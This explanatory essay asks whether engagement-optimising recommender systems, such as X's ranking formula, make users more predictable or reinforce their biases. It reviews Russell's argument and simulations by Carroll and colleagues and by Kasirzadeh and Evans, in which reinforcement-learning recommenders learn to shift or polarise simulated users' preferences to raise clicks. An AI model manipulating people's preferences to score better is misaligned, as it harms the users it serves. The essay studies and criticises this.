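# How recommender systems can make people more predictable and reinforce their biases

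## What recommender systems optimise, and what predictability and bias mean

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually by predicting how that person will respond to each one. Recommenders pick the posts in a social media feed, the next video on YouTube or TikTok, the films on a streaming service's front page and the products in an online shop. Most are designed to increase engagement, meaning the behaviour a platform counts, such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and return visits. The question is whether these systems can also change their users, even though that is not their goal, by making them easier to predict or reinforcing the biases they already had.

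### How a feed is built

Most platforms keep their ranking code private, but X (formerly Twitter) has published large parts of its own since 2023, so its "For You" feed is a good worked example.

Each time a user opens the feed, X starts with a pool of about 1,700 candidate posts, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced the 2025 version of the code. Some posts come from accounts the user follows, and X uses models of the user's interests to find the rest from other accounts. Filters then remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that carry a safety flag.

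Next comes prediction. In the notes to its May 2026 release, X (2026) describes a transformer (the type of neural network behind chat assistants) that takes in the user's history of likes, replies and shares. For each candidate post it puts out a probability for each of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. The company claims to have removed every hand-written measure of relevance, which leaves past engagement to settle what counts as relevant. A weighted sum turns the fifteen probabilities into one number, and the feed shows the posts with the highest numbers:

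$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) lists the working weights that X published in August 2026. A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply 5, and sharing the post by copying its link 20. Blocking the author has a weight of −31.2 and reporting the post −234. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will take that action, not the number of likes or reports the post has collected. The day after publication, X's engineers added a note to correct readers who thought that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so for a typical post the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

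This table shows the sum for two posts, using invented weights and probabilities. Each cell gives the probability, followed by its contribution to the score.

| Response | Invented weight | Post A: a friend's holiday photo | Post B: an angry post about a politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| Reply | 8 | 0.005 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.24 |
| Share | 4 | 0.01 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.04 |
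| Report | −200 | 0.0001 → −0.02 | 0.0005 → −0.10 |
| Score | | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The angry post ranks higher, although the viewer is more than twice as likely to like the photo and five times as likely to report the angry post. If the weight on replies is halved, the photo ranks higher, with a score of 0.14 against 0.10, even though the viewer's probabilities haven't changed. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes predicting responses, which is a forecasting task, from setting the weights, which is the platform's judgement about what each response is worth. X has revised its judgement about replies, lowering their weight from 13.5 in the 2023 code to 5.0 in the August 2026 release.

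X's published code is incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which the 2025 code depends on models, services, lists or settings that X had left out. The August 2026 release still omits the systems that use Grok, the company's language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. But the scoring formula has kept its additive form from 2023 to 2026. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the same general steps, predicting a score for each item and showing the highest first, as the basis of systems ranging from shopping carousels to social media timelines.

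### This click or the next thousand

Every term in X's sum concerns one person's response to one post. A system that optimises only the response to the item it is showing now is *myopic*. A *long-horizon* system optimises the sum of responses over many future items or visits. If $r_t$ is the response at visit $t$, the myopic system picks the item with the highest expected $r_t$, and the long-horizon system picks the item with the highest expected value of

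$$r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots + r_{t+T}$$

The difference between myopic and long-horizon systems matters when an item can change the tastes of the person who sees it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system chooses between two items at the first of ten visits. Item A has a 20% chance of a click and leaves the viewer's tastes unchanged, so showing similar items at all ten visits gets 2.0 clicks on average. Item B has only a 15% chance, but seeing it draws the viewer towards a subject on which later items have a 30% chance. Showing B first and those items at the other nine visits gets an average of 0.15 + 9 × 0.30 = 2.85 clicks. A myopic system shows A because it is more likely to be clicked immediately, while a long-horizon system that has learned how B changes later clicks shows B.

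The long-horizon objective therefore contains an *incentive* to change the viewer. A behaviour is incentivised when it would raise the system's score, which doesn't require the software to have wishes or plans. The system may never learn the behaviour; for example, a long-horizon system with a poor model of its users might never find the path through item B.

A system with a myopic objective can still change people. If item B has a 25% chance of an immediate click, the myopic system shows it too, for the sake of that click, and the viewer's tastes move just as far. The system isn't rewarded for changing the viewer, but the change happens anyway. Much of the argument about recommenders misses this distinction, with one side showing that a system has no reason to alter its users and the other replying that users have changed.

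X's formula, as published, looks myopic. The weight on follows is a partial exception, because a follow matters mainly for the posts it brings in later.

### Clicks, wants and the feedback loop

A click is evidence of what a person wants, though not always good evidence. *Revealed preference* is what a person's behaviour seems to show they want, and *stated preference* is what they say they want. Someone who spends the hour before midnight watching clips of strangers arguing has revealed a preference for such clips, but may say the next morning that they would rather have slept. Stated preferences can also be inaccurate, but a system trained only on behaviour takes no account of them. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, asks researchers to measure behaviour, preference and value separately, because clicks and views record what people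 do, and what people want may differ between an impulsive moment and a considered one.

X's score is based almost entirely on revealed preferences. The clearest exception is the "not interested" button, which lets users state a preference directly and has a large weight of −43.2. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, which discussed an earlier version of the formula, described the heavy weight on negative feedback as good news because people can use that feedback to steer the feed away from what they don't want. It also said more explicit controls would be better.

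Whatever people do with the feed becomes the data for the next round of predictions. This is the *feedback loop*: the system's output changes behaviour, and that behaviour becomes its next training data. De Pasquale and colleagues write the user's half of the loop as two equations:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, y^r_t) \qquad\qquad y_t = g(x_t, y^r_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the person's internal state (tastes, opinions, habits), $y^r_t$ is what the recommender shows, and $y_t$ is what the person then does. In the right-hand equation, behaviour depends on both the person's state and what the recommender shows, while in the left-hand equation, what the recommender shows can change the person's state. The recommender records $y_t$ but never observes $x_t$.

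A person's behaviour can change while their preferences stay the same. Suppose someone likes football, cooking, music and politics equally, but their first few clicks are on football. The system shows more football, the person clicks on some of it, and after a month 85% of their recorded clicks are on football, even though they would still pick each subject a quarter of the time if all four were shown side by side. The next model trains on that record. It contains no clicks on the cooking videos that the system never showed, and the model can easily treat the missing clicks as lack of interest. De Pasquale and colleagues list this problem, called exposure bias, among the standard distortions in recommender data.

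A *preference shift* is a change in what a person would choose from the same set of options. The football case involves no such change. To detect a shift, a researcher has to hold the options fixed, but the options recorded in ordinary platform logs aren't fixed.

### Predictability in numbers

*Predictability* is how well one can guess a person's next choice. There are two usual ways to measure it. The simpler is the accuracy of the best guess. The other is entropy, which measures how spread out the choices are, in bits:

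$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of choices that go to option $i$. A person who picks equally among four topics has an entropy of 2 bits: two yes-or-no questions are enough to pin down the choice, and no cleverer questioning does better. The best guess is right 25% of the time. A person who picks the same topics in the proportions 85, 5, 5 and 5 has an entropy of about 0.85 bits, and anyone who always guesses the favourite is right 85% of the time. (That the two figures look alike is a coincidence.)

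Entropy and prediction accuracy can give different results. Someone who splits their choices evenly between two topics has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who gives half their choices to one topic and divides the rest evenly among three others has an entropy of about 1.79 bits. The best guess is right half the time for both of them, so a study that reports only accuracy would find them equally predictable.

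Both measures also depend on what the guesser knows. A person who reads about one of four topics each day, in strict rotation, spreads their choices evenly, which gives 2 bits, yet a guesser who knows the rotation and yesterday's topic is right every day. Rising accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether the person has become more regular, the platform has learned more about a person who stayed the same, or the platform has narrowed the options it offers, as in the football case.

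A system that counts clicks does better with people who are both predictable and responsive. Suppose a feed has a single slot, and the viewer clicks only when it shows the topic they would have picked anyway. The best possible system gets a click 25% of the time with the even-handed chooser and 85% of the time with the lopsided one, which is 3.4 times as often. Predictability alone is not enough, because a person who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but gives the system no clicks.

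### Bias, and three things a system can do with it

A *bias* is a systematic error or slant in judgement or choice. Someone whose ten guesses at a quantity all come out too high is biased, whereas someone whose guesses scatter widely around the true value is imprecise. Identifying a bias requires a standard, either a true answer or an even-handed way of choosing, so merely preferring football to cooking is not a bias. Bias is also different from predictability, since a radiologist who reads every scan correctly is highly predictable but unbiased.

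In engineering papers, "bias" usually describes the software or its data. De Pasquale and colleagues use it for the mistakes a system makes when the patterns it learned from its data misrepresent the world. For claims about people, one has to ask whose bias it is and where it came from.

Suppose readers see pairs of posts about the same event. The posts in each pair are equally accurate and well written, but one is hostile to the opposing political party and the other is neutral. An even-handed reader picks the hostile post half the time. Another reader picks it 60% of the time, and a recommender trained on that reader's clicks comes to predict 60%. The system has *learned* the bias. If the reader still picks the hostile post 60% of the time from similar pairs a year later, there is no sign that the reader has changed.

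If the reader's figure has risen to 70% because of what the system showed, the system has *reinforced* the bias. If the even-handed reader has moved from 50% to 60% for the same reason, the system has *induced* a bias. Showing either requires a comparison with similar people who did not use the system, since an election campaign could produce the same change. The comparison can also reveal reinforcement that a before-and-after measurement would miss, as when a reader stays at 60% but would have drifted down to 55% without the feed.

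A system can make a feed far more slanted than its user without changing the user's preferences. Sorting by score always puts the post the user is more likely to click first. For the reader who prefers the hostile post 60% of the time, a feed with one slot and no correction for variety shows the hostile post 100% of the time. This is *bias amplification*, which means that the output is more biased than the data behind it. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that small differences in score can produce large differences in visibility even when the predictions are perfect. Whether repeatedly seeing hostile posts then moves the reader from 60% to 70% is a separate empirical question.

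### Three views

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that rewarding a system for winning clicks also rewards it for changing people so that they are easier to predict. A second view, which Lerman's paper takes, is that recommenders exploit habits and biases people already have, especially the fast, automatic reactions that are easiest to predict. A third view is that both effects are small in practice, even if theory allows for larger ones.

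## The view that recommenders are rewarded for changing people

Stuart Russell, who teaches at Berkeley and co-wrote a widely used AI textbook, made this argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The book is about AI in general, and Russell uses social media as his example of software that pursues the goal its makers gave it and does something they didn't want.

### Russell's argument

In Russell's account, a recommender system's goal is to get as many clicks as possible. People's tastes can change, and some tastes bring in more clicks than others. Russell therefore thinks a system that moves people towards those tastes will get more clicks than one that only finds out what people already like and shows them more of it.

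In an interview with the World Economic Forum, he explained how software could learn to do this without any information about what people are. The software represents each person only as a click history, which lists the last hundred or thousand items it showed them and whether they clicked on each. From many histories it learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next item given the history so far. If training favours the policy with the highest long-term rate of clicking, it may select one that sends people "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else" who clicks more. Each item has only a small effect, but people see hundreds of them a day.

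Russell then argues that predictable people are the easiest to get clicks from, because a system that can guess what someone will click on can show them that. He also makes the empirical claim that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably. If so, a policy that maximises clicks will push people towards the extremes, even though nobody asked for that and the software has no concept of politics. *Human Compatible* lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

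Russell is more cautious about the evidence than about the logic. He told the World Economic Forum that the companies keep the relevant facts private, and that the data outsiders can analyse is suggestive but not conclusive. He qualified his statement that the algorithms have learnt to manipulate people by saying that this is what his group's mathematical models imply. He also hedged the claim about extremists in his Reith Lectures on BBC radio, where he said that users with more extreme preferences "seemed to be more predictable" (quoted in the New Statesman, 2021).

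The claim that people with extreme views are easier to predict is the weakest step in the argument, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A reader who opens every article in one centrist newspaper and ignores everything else is as easy to predict as a reader who does the same with a far-right website. The argument only requires that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others and that a feed can move people towards the easier ones. Those tastes could be for anything, including football or cooking.

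Russell's claim is about a system that gives up some clicks today to have a more profitable user later. A feed full of angry politics doesn't show that he is right either, because a myopic system would also produce that feed if angry politics got clicks today.

### An example over 100 items

Suppose a system will show someone 100 items, all on topic A or all on topic B. The person always clicks on topic A at a rate of 0.5. They click on topic B at a rate of only 0.4 at first, but after ten showings they have acquired a taste for it and the rate rises to 0.8. The expected numbers of clicks are:

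$$\text{A: } 100 \times 0.5 = 50 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 10 \times 0.4 + 90 \times 0.8 = 76$$

A myopic system compares A's 0.5 expected clicks with B's 0.4 and shows A. It makes the same comparison at every item, so it never reaches the point where B becomes the better choice. A long-horizon system that accurately predicts how the person will respond shows B and gets 26 more clicks. Looking fourteen items ahead is enough, because by then B has 7.2 expected clicks in total and A has 7.0.

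Many long-horizon systems use *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training in which software tries out actions and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. These systems usually give less weight to rewards that are further away. A click that comes $t$ items later counts for $\gamma^t$ of a click, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and setting $\gamma$ to 0 makes the system myopic. Over a long run, the discounted values of the two topics are

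$$V_A = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad V_B = \frac{0.4 + 0.4\,\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma}$$

B is worth more when $\gamma^{10}$ is above 0.25, that is, when $\gamma$ is above about 0.87. A system that discounts future rewards more steeply will still choose A, even though it gives them some weight.

A system needs the right data to discover that topic B is better in the long run. B looks like the worse topic for the first ten showings, so a system that gives up after three won't find out. A system with records of many people who happened to see ten items on B could find out. Even a myopic system would keep showing B if an unrelated experiment had already shown this person ten items on it, because 0.8 is more than 0.5.

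### Predictable people and people who click

Russell's argument conflates two objectives. At one point in the interview, he says the system makes people more likely to click, and at another, he says predictability brings in revenue. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) restates the argument purely in terms of prediction, saying that a recommender can predict its users better if it makes them more predictable. That is true, but a system rewarded for accurate predictions would change people in different ways from one rewarded for clicks.

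Adding a topic C, which bores people, shows the difference. Its click rate starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.05 after ten showings. Before showing each item, the system also guesses whether the person will click, always choosing the likelier answer.

| Topic shown 100 times | Click rate, first ten items | Click rate afterwards | Expected clicks | Expected correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
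| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 76 | 78 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8.5 | 91.5 |

A system rewarded for accuracy would choose C and end up with very accurate forecasts of a person who had almost stopped clicking. A system rewarded for clicks would choose B and avoid C.

Getting more clicks and making people more predictable can also conflict for a single person. Suppose someone clicks on one item in ten. The guess that they won't click is right 90% of the time. If a feed gets them to click on every second item, it receives five times as many clicks, but the best guess is right only half the time. A system that is rewarded for clicks is therefore rewarded for making this person less predictable.

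An objective like X's ranking formula favours people who respond reliably to something the system can supply. Many of them will also be predictable, which is probably why favouring responsive people is so easy to confuse with favouring predictable ones. But the formula gives no credit for certainty itself, so a post that the viewer will surely ignore gains nothing from being easy to predict.

### A simulation with easy and difficult tastes

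Russell co-wrote *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which turned the argument into a working model. The researchers trained recommenders on an entirely simulated population of users and measured how the users' preferences changed.

In the simulation, a preference is a direction on a circle, measured in degrees, and so is the content of each item. The engagement from an item is the cosine of the angle between the two. It is 1 when the item matches the user's taste exactly, 0 when the two are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. At each step the recommender offers a *slate*, a mixture of content, and the user chooses an item from it with probability

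$$P(x) \propto P(s = x)\, e^{\beta\, x \cdot u}$$

where $P(s=x)$ is the share of the slate that item $x$ takes up, $u$ is the user's preference and $x \cdot u$ is the engagement. The number $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow preferences. When $\beta$ is 0 the user picks at random from the slate, and as it grows, the user picks the best match more and more reliably.

Carroll and colleagues made $\beta$ depend on where the user's preference lies, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a peak of 4 at 270°. Suppose that half of a slate matches the user's taste exactly and the other half is at right angles to it. A user with a $\beta$ of 1 picks a matching item 73% of the time, and a user with a $\beta$ of 4 does so 98% of the time. Average engagement is therefore 0.73 and 0.98 respectively, so a recommender gets more engagement from users whose tastes are near 270°.

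Simulated users always choose something because the model gives them no option to ignore the whole slate. Carroll and colleagues call this unrealistic and suggest adding such an option. Without it, no simulated user can become someone who predictably doesn't click, like the viewer of topic C, so every predictable user is also one who predictably clicks.

The users' preferences also change. Carroll and colleagues adapted a theory from economics in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be able to satisfy, while staying partly attached to their current ones. The simulated users expect future slates of recommendations to look like the one they have just seen, so a recommender can shift their preferences towards one kind of content by showing them a lot of it.

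All the users started with preferences around 130° on a circle. Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender with a discount factor of 0, which made it myopic, and another with 0.99. The long-horizon recommender drove the users' preferences strongly away from where they began and gathered them in one region of the circle. Its engagement was 7.49, 31% higher than the myopic recommender's 5.71.

Carroll and colleagues then scored the same choices by the preferences the users had at the start. On that measure, the long-horizon recommender got −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99. A score near zero means that, on balance, users would have neither liked nor disliked these choices at the start. The score can be this low because a taste at 270° is 140° away from one at 130°, so an item that suits the new taste perfectly scores −0.77 by the old one.

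The myopic recommender moved people in the same direction, though much less, as a side effect of chasing engagement one step at a time.

### Safe shifts and the penalty

Engagement scores don't measure such changes. A system that replaced all of someone's preferences would still score well if the person stayed engaged. Carroll and colleagues wanted a score that reflected these changes, without having to say in general which ones are bad. They defined a few *safe shifts*, ways for preferences to develop that they were willing to trust, and penalised a recommender for departing from them.

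They used two. The first is no change at all, so that the person keeps their initial preferences. The second is the change that the person would have undergone with a recommender that chose at random, which the paper calls the *natural* shift. The distance between what a recommender did and a safe shift is the engagement its items got from the person as they became, minus the engagement the same items would have got from the person as they would have been:

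$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_t) - \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{safe}})\right]$$

Here $u_t$ is the person's actual preference at step $t$, $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the preference they would have had under the safe shift, and $\hat r_t$ is the engagement from the chosen item, calculated using the preference in the brackets. $D$ is large for a recommender that gets its engagement only by changing people's preferences.

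The penalised objective is engagement minus a multiple of each of the two distances. Since each distance already contains the ordinary engagement, the terms can be regrouped. With each distance weighted at one third, the objective is proportional to

$$\hat r_t(u_t) + \hat r_t(u_0) + \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{random}})$$

Carroll and colleagues trained this version. It favors items that would suit the person as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have become with a random feed. The results below are averaged over 1,000 simulated runs.

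| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by preferences after a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty kept people much closer to where they started, and it raised the sum for the long-horizon recommender from 6.33 to 16.05. But the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that same sum, so the improvement shows that the training worked, not that the sum is a good measure of what is good for people.

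The penalty also reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this slightly lower, but it is a fall of almost 30%, and it left the long-horizon recommender with less engagement than the myopic one it was supposed to improve on. A company that adopted long-horizon training to raise engagement would have little reason to accept that loss. The myopic recommender, by contrast, got more engagement with the penalty than without it. Choosing the best item at each step doesn't guarantee the highest total engagement when preferences change, so a change to the objective can raise the total by accident.

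These scores all depend on knowing people's preferences, but real platforms can observe only what people choose. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second model to infer preferences from simulated slates and choices, without giving it the rules for how preferences change. They used it to forecast how a new recommender would affect people before deployment. The model correctly ranked the penalised long-horizon recommender above the unpenalised one. But it estimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33, so it underestimated the damage. The method also needs a formula for how people choose given their preferences. The simulated users followed a known formula, but real users do not.

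Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a reinforcement learning system would act on its incentive, and that not all real settings will have that property. They built a reachable region of easy-to-satisfy tastes into the simulation. The experiment adds to Russell's argument by showing that ordinary training will find such a region if one exists, and that engagement will rise as it does.

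### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulate a case closer to Russell's political example. They call it *user tampering* when a recommender manipulates someone's opinions through its suggestions as part of a policy for raising long-term engagement.

In one example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. A recommender that has only their clicks as data can't tell them apart, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Future clicks therefore depend on people's actual interests and opinions, which the recommender doesn't observe but can change. This means it can get a reward either by showing people what they want or by changing what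 they want and then showing them that.

Kasirzadeh and Evans define two conditions. Tampering is *learnable* if the recommender can influence people's opinions and would gain by doing so. A recommender *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, it has learned to recommend something that the same training would not have led it to recommend in a world where recommendations had no effect on opinions. The second condition is useful because it separates a system that shows political posts because people click on them from one that shows them because of their effect on people's opinions. It is very difficult to apply outside a simulation, since nobody can rerun the training in a world where recommendations don't affect opinions.

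In their experiment, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and gets one point per click. The five users have different probabilities of clicking on each source:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
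| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, users' opinions change by one rule. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, and the same happens in reverse for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the probabilities at 0.75 so that nobody would click on everything. They based the rule on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

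The paper doesn't give the size of the factor, but a made-up value of 1.1 shows how much a recommender could gain by changing the user. A recommender that shows the strong left user 30 left-wing posts gets 12 clicks on average. If it shows seven right-wing posts first, it gets an average of only 0.7 clicks from them, but they raise the user's click rate for left-wing posts from 0.4 to the cap of 0.75. The remaining 23 left-wing posts then bring in an average of 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18.

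Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. They then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each user. For most of the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts, which allowed it to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, although they rarely clicked on these, and in the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which they did click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The same phases appeared with four kinds of user that were not included in training.

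The recommender showed the centrist centrist posts, because the rule gave it no way to change that user. The centrist and the two strong partisans all started with a best click rate of 0.4, so in this simulation partisans were no easier to please at the outset. The recommender tampered with the partisans because their click rates could rise. Russell gave a different reason, that extreme people are more predictable.

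The gain from tampering may have been small. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their recommender with a crude one that picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then kept to whichever had done best. The two recommenders earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more concerning, because training kept arriving at the harmful policy when a much less harmful one was nearly as good. But the comparison is hard to interpret, because the crude recommender also polarised people. About a third of its ten random posts would have come from the opposing side, and each of those could raise the user's click rate. Comparing the trained recommender with the best policy that never shows opposing posts would have measured the gain from tampering more clearly.

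The training method Kasirzadeh and Evans chose also limits what their result means for real platforms. They used simple Q-learning, which is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually. Industrial systems use versions with neural networks, which have no such guarantee. Kasirzadeh and Evans avoided those versions because training might have settled on a harmless policy even when tampering earned more reward. The experiment therefore identifies the best policy in a small artificial world, and a large system dealing with millions of items and noisy, distracted people might never find the equivalent.

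As in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the researchers specified how people change. The two simulations use opposite mechanisms, since one draws people towards what they see and the other drives them away from it. Both support the claim that training for engagement can teach a system to make people more profitable, if a feed can change them in that way and the system looks far enough ahead. Neither shows whether real people change in these ways, which field experiments would have to test, or whether deployed systems look far enough ahead. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied when training makes a system act on such an incentive, and they included the case where the system changes nobody's opinions but attracts more of the people who are easy to serve.

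Someone could also build such a system on purpose. In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, which builds on the tampering experiment, Sparr (2022) gave simulated recommenders rewards designed to encourage manipulation. Sparr's stated aim was to point out a possible future use, and Sparr doesn't claim that anyone is doing this now.

### Which changes are wrong

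Click data can't show whether a recommender harmed someone by changing their tastes. In the example with topics A and B, suppose B is chess lessons, which are dull until one has seen ten of them. A system that shows B changes the person's tastes to get clicks, but many people would welcome the change. They might not if B were clips of strangers shouting at each other, yet the system gets 76 clicks in both cases, and the click histories could be identical.

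One can't simply forbid software to change people's preferences. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, points out that newborn babies don't have the preferences of adults, so everyone's tastes come from experience. He asks whether a machine should try to help a person as they are in 2022, the same person in 2035, or some average over time. He also worries that a machine could gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and notes that culture and propaganda already do something similar for those in power.

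Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss a proposal to build a fixed model of what someone likes and reward the recommender for the engagement that this model predicts, instead of the engagement the recommender actually gets. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the person. But if the person becomes interested in politics without the recommender's influence, the system will go on treating them as someone who isn't. Updating the model from the person's behaviour would fix that, but also bring back the reward for changing the behaviour.

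Carroll and colleagues' penalty has a version of the same problem. They call the use of initial preferences "very crude" and say they don't want a system that tries to keep people as they are, so they try to allow for natural change by using a random feed. Ideally, they write, the standard would be how someone's preferences would develop if they could see all the available content and had full control over the process. Since nobody can observe such a person, they substitute someone whose feed is random. But a random feed also influences people. In their simulation it made people drift towards the weaker of the two peaks, and it is hard to see why they ought to have ended up there.

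Ashton and Franklin object that neither standard depends on what the person wants. Some people welcome changes that a recommender causes, such as learning chess, which a random feed would probably never have taught them. Ashton and Franklin write that "causal analysis alone won't cut it" for telling welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They propose using *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gave him a taste for mushrooms would help him, but giving the same taste to someone who had no wish for it would go against that person's wishes about themselves.

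People also have preferences about how they change. Most are happy to develop new tastes through learning and experience, but object when somebody else engineers the change without their permission. Ashton and Franklin count such engineering as manipulation even if the person knows about it and understands how it works.

They suggest that a recommender could ask for consent. Film ratings already warn people about a film's content, and a recommender that could predict how an item would affect someone's preferences could warn them about that. It could also tell people what it has inferred about them, for instance that they like musicals from the 1970s, and let them say whether that is right.

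This requires a system that can forecast how an item will change a particular person, and Carroll and colleagues managed that only for simulated people whose rule for choosing they knew. It also fits badly with how feeds work, because in the example no single item on topic B changes anybody much, so the person would have to consent to the whole series. It would probably be more practical to ask people how they would like their tastes to change, such as towards chess and away from shouting, and to check from time to time whether this was happening.

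Ashton and Franklin acknowledge a loophole in which a recommender first changes people's meta-preferences and then changes their preferences with their full approval. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, but changing that wish may take something like a chronic illness. They leave open how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences.

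The problem is most serious for political extremism, the case Russell cares about most. People who have become extremists are often glad of it and think they were naive before, so by the standard of their current meta-preferences nothing went wrong. Many of them might have refused the change if asked beforehand. That earlier answer is the better guide to whether they consented, but a platform can get it only from people who have not yet started using the feed.

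## The view that recommenders exploit habits people already have

On the second view, people already have habits that are frequent, regular and easy to set off, and a system trained on behaviour learns which items set them off. Unlike Russell's argument, this view doesn't require a feed to change people. If someone has never been able to walk away from an argument, a feed can keep them up until one in the morning just by showing them arguments.

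These habits are mostly *automatic* (fast and impulsive) rather than *reflective* (deliberate). Many researchers call these two kinds of behaviour system 1 and system 2, terms that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made popular in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

Even a myopic system gains from exploiting a habit, and remedies designed for Russell's problem can fail to prevent this. For instance, Carroll and colleagues' penalty is zero if nobody's preferences change, no matter how compulsively people use the feed.

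The two views also differ on what should happen when someone stops using the feed. A taste that the feed created should last at least a while and show up in what the person chooses elsewhere, whereas the person should act less on a habit they already had once the feed is no longer triggering it.

### Why reflexes fill the record

Lerman gives a general argument for this view. A platform records both automatic and reflective behaviour, but automatic responses are faster, more frequent and more alike from one person to the next. They are also easier to predict, so software trained to predict behaviour learns mostly to model people's reflexes.

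Snap decisions can dominate a recommender's training because people make so many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that someone makes 200 snap decisions a day about whether to stop at a post, and five considered decisions about what to read or watch. If every decision counts equally in training, the snap decisions account for about 98% of the system's score, and a model that got all five considered decisions wrong would lose only about 2%.

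Lerman adds that people rely more on simple rules when they have too much to look at, which makes them even more predictable, and cites research on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. If this is right, collecting more data won't help, because most of it will record more reflexes. A more accurate model could make things worse by finding the triggers for those reflexes more reliably. Lerman also doubts that transparency is enough, since people who know exactly how a feed works still react to what it shows them.

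The paper proposes a framework and a research agenda but reports no new experiments. Its claim about frequency is hard to dispute. Its claim that automatic behaviour is easier to predict is less certain, because plenty of considered behaviour is regular too. Someone who chose a newspaper after careful thought and has read it every morning since is very predictable. Lerman proposes experiments to separate impulsive from considered responses, and these could also test which are easier to predict.

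MusicLab, an older experiment that Lerman discusses, shows how a simple habit can affect which songs become popular, even without personalisation. Salganik, Dodds and Watts asked people to evaluate songs by unknown artists and ranked the songs by earlier downloads. People predictably pay most attention to the top of a list, so songs with a few early downloads got more of them. A handful of songs came to dominate, but it was hard to predict which ones, because the winners varied widely between identical runs and a song's quality, measured in a control group, was a poor guide to its success.

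### A model of impulse and reflection

A company that wanted only to please its users could still mistake their habits for their wishes. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks itself accordingly. The maker sells the pantry like any other appliance, so the maker doesn't profit when the owner overeats. But if the pantry takes every biscuit eaten at midnight as evidence of what the owner wants, it will order more biscuits. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, argue more generally that algorithms that learn preferences from behaviour get them wrong when psychological biases affect people's decisions.

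Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modeled this idea mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who judges only by the empty bowl will refill it, whether the guest who emptied it loved the chips or was hoping the host would move the bowl somewhere else.

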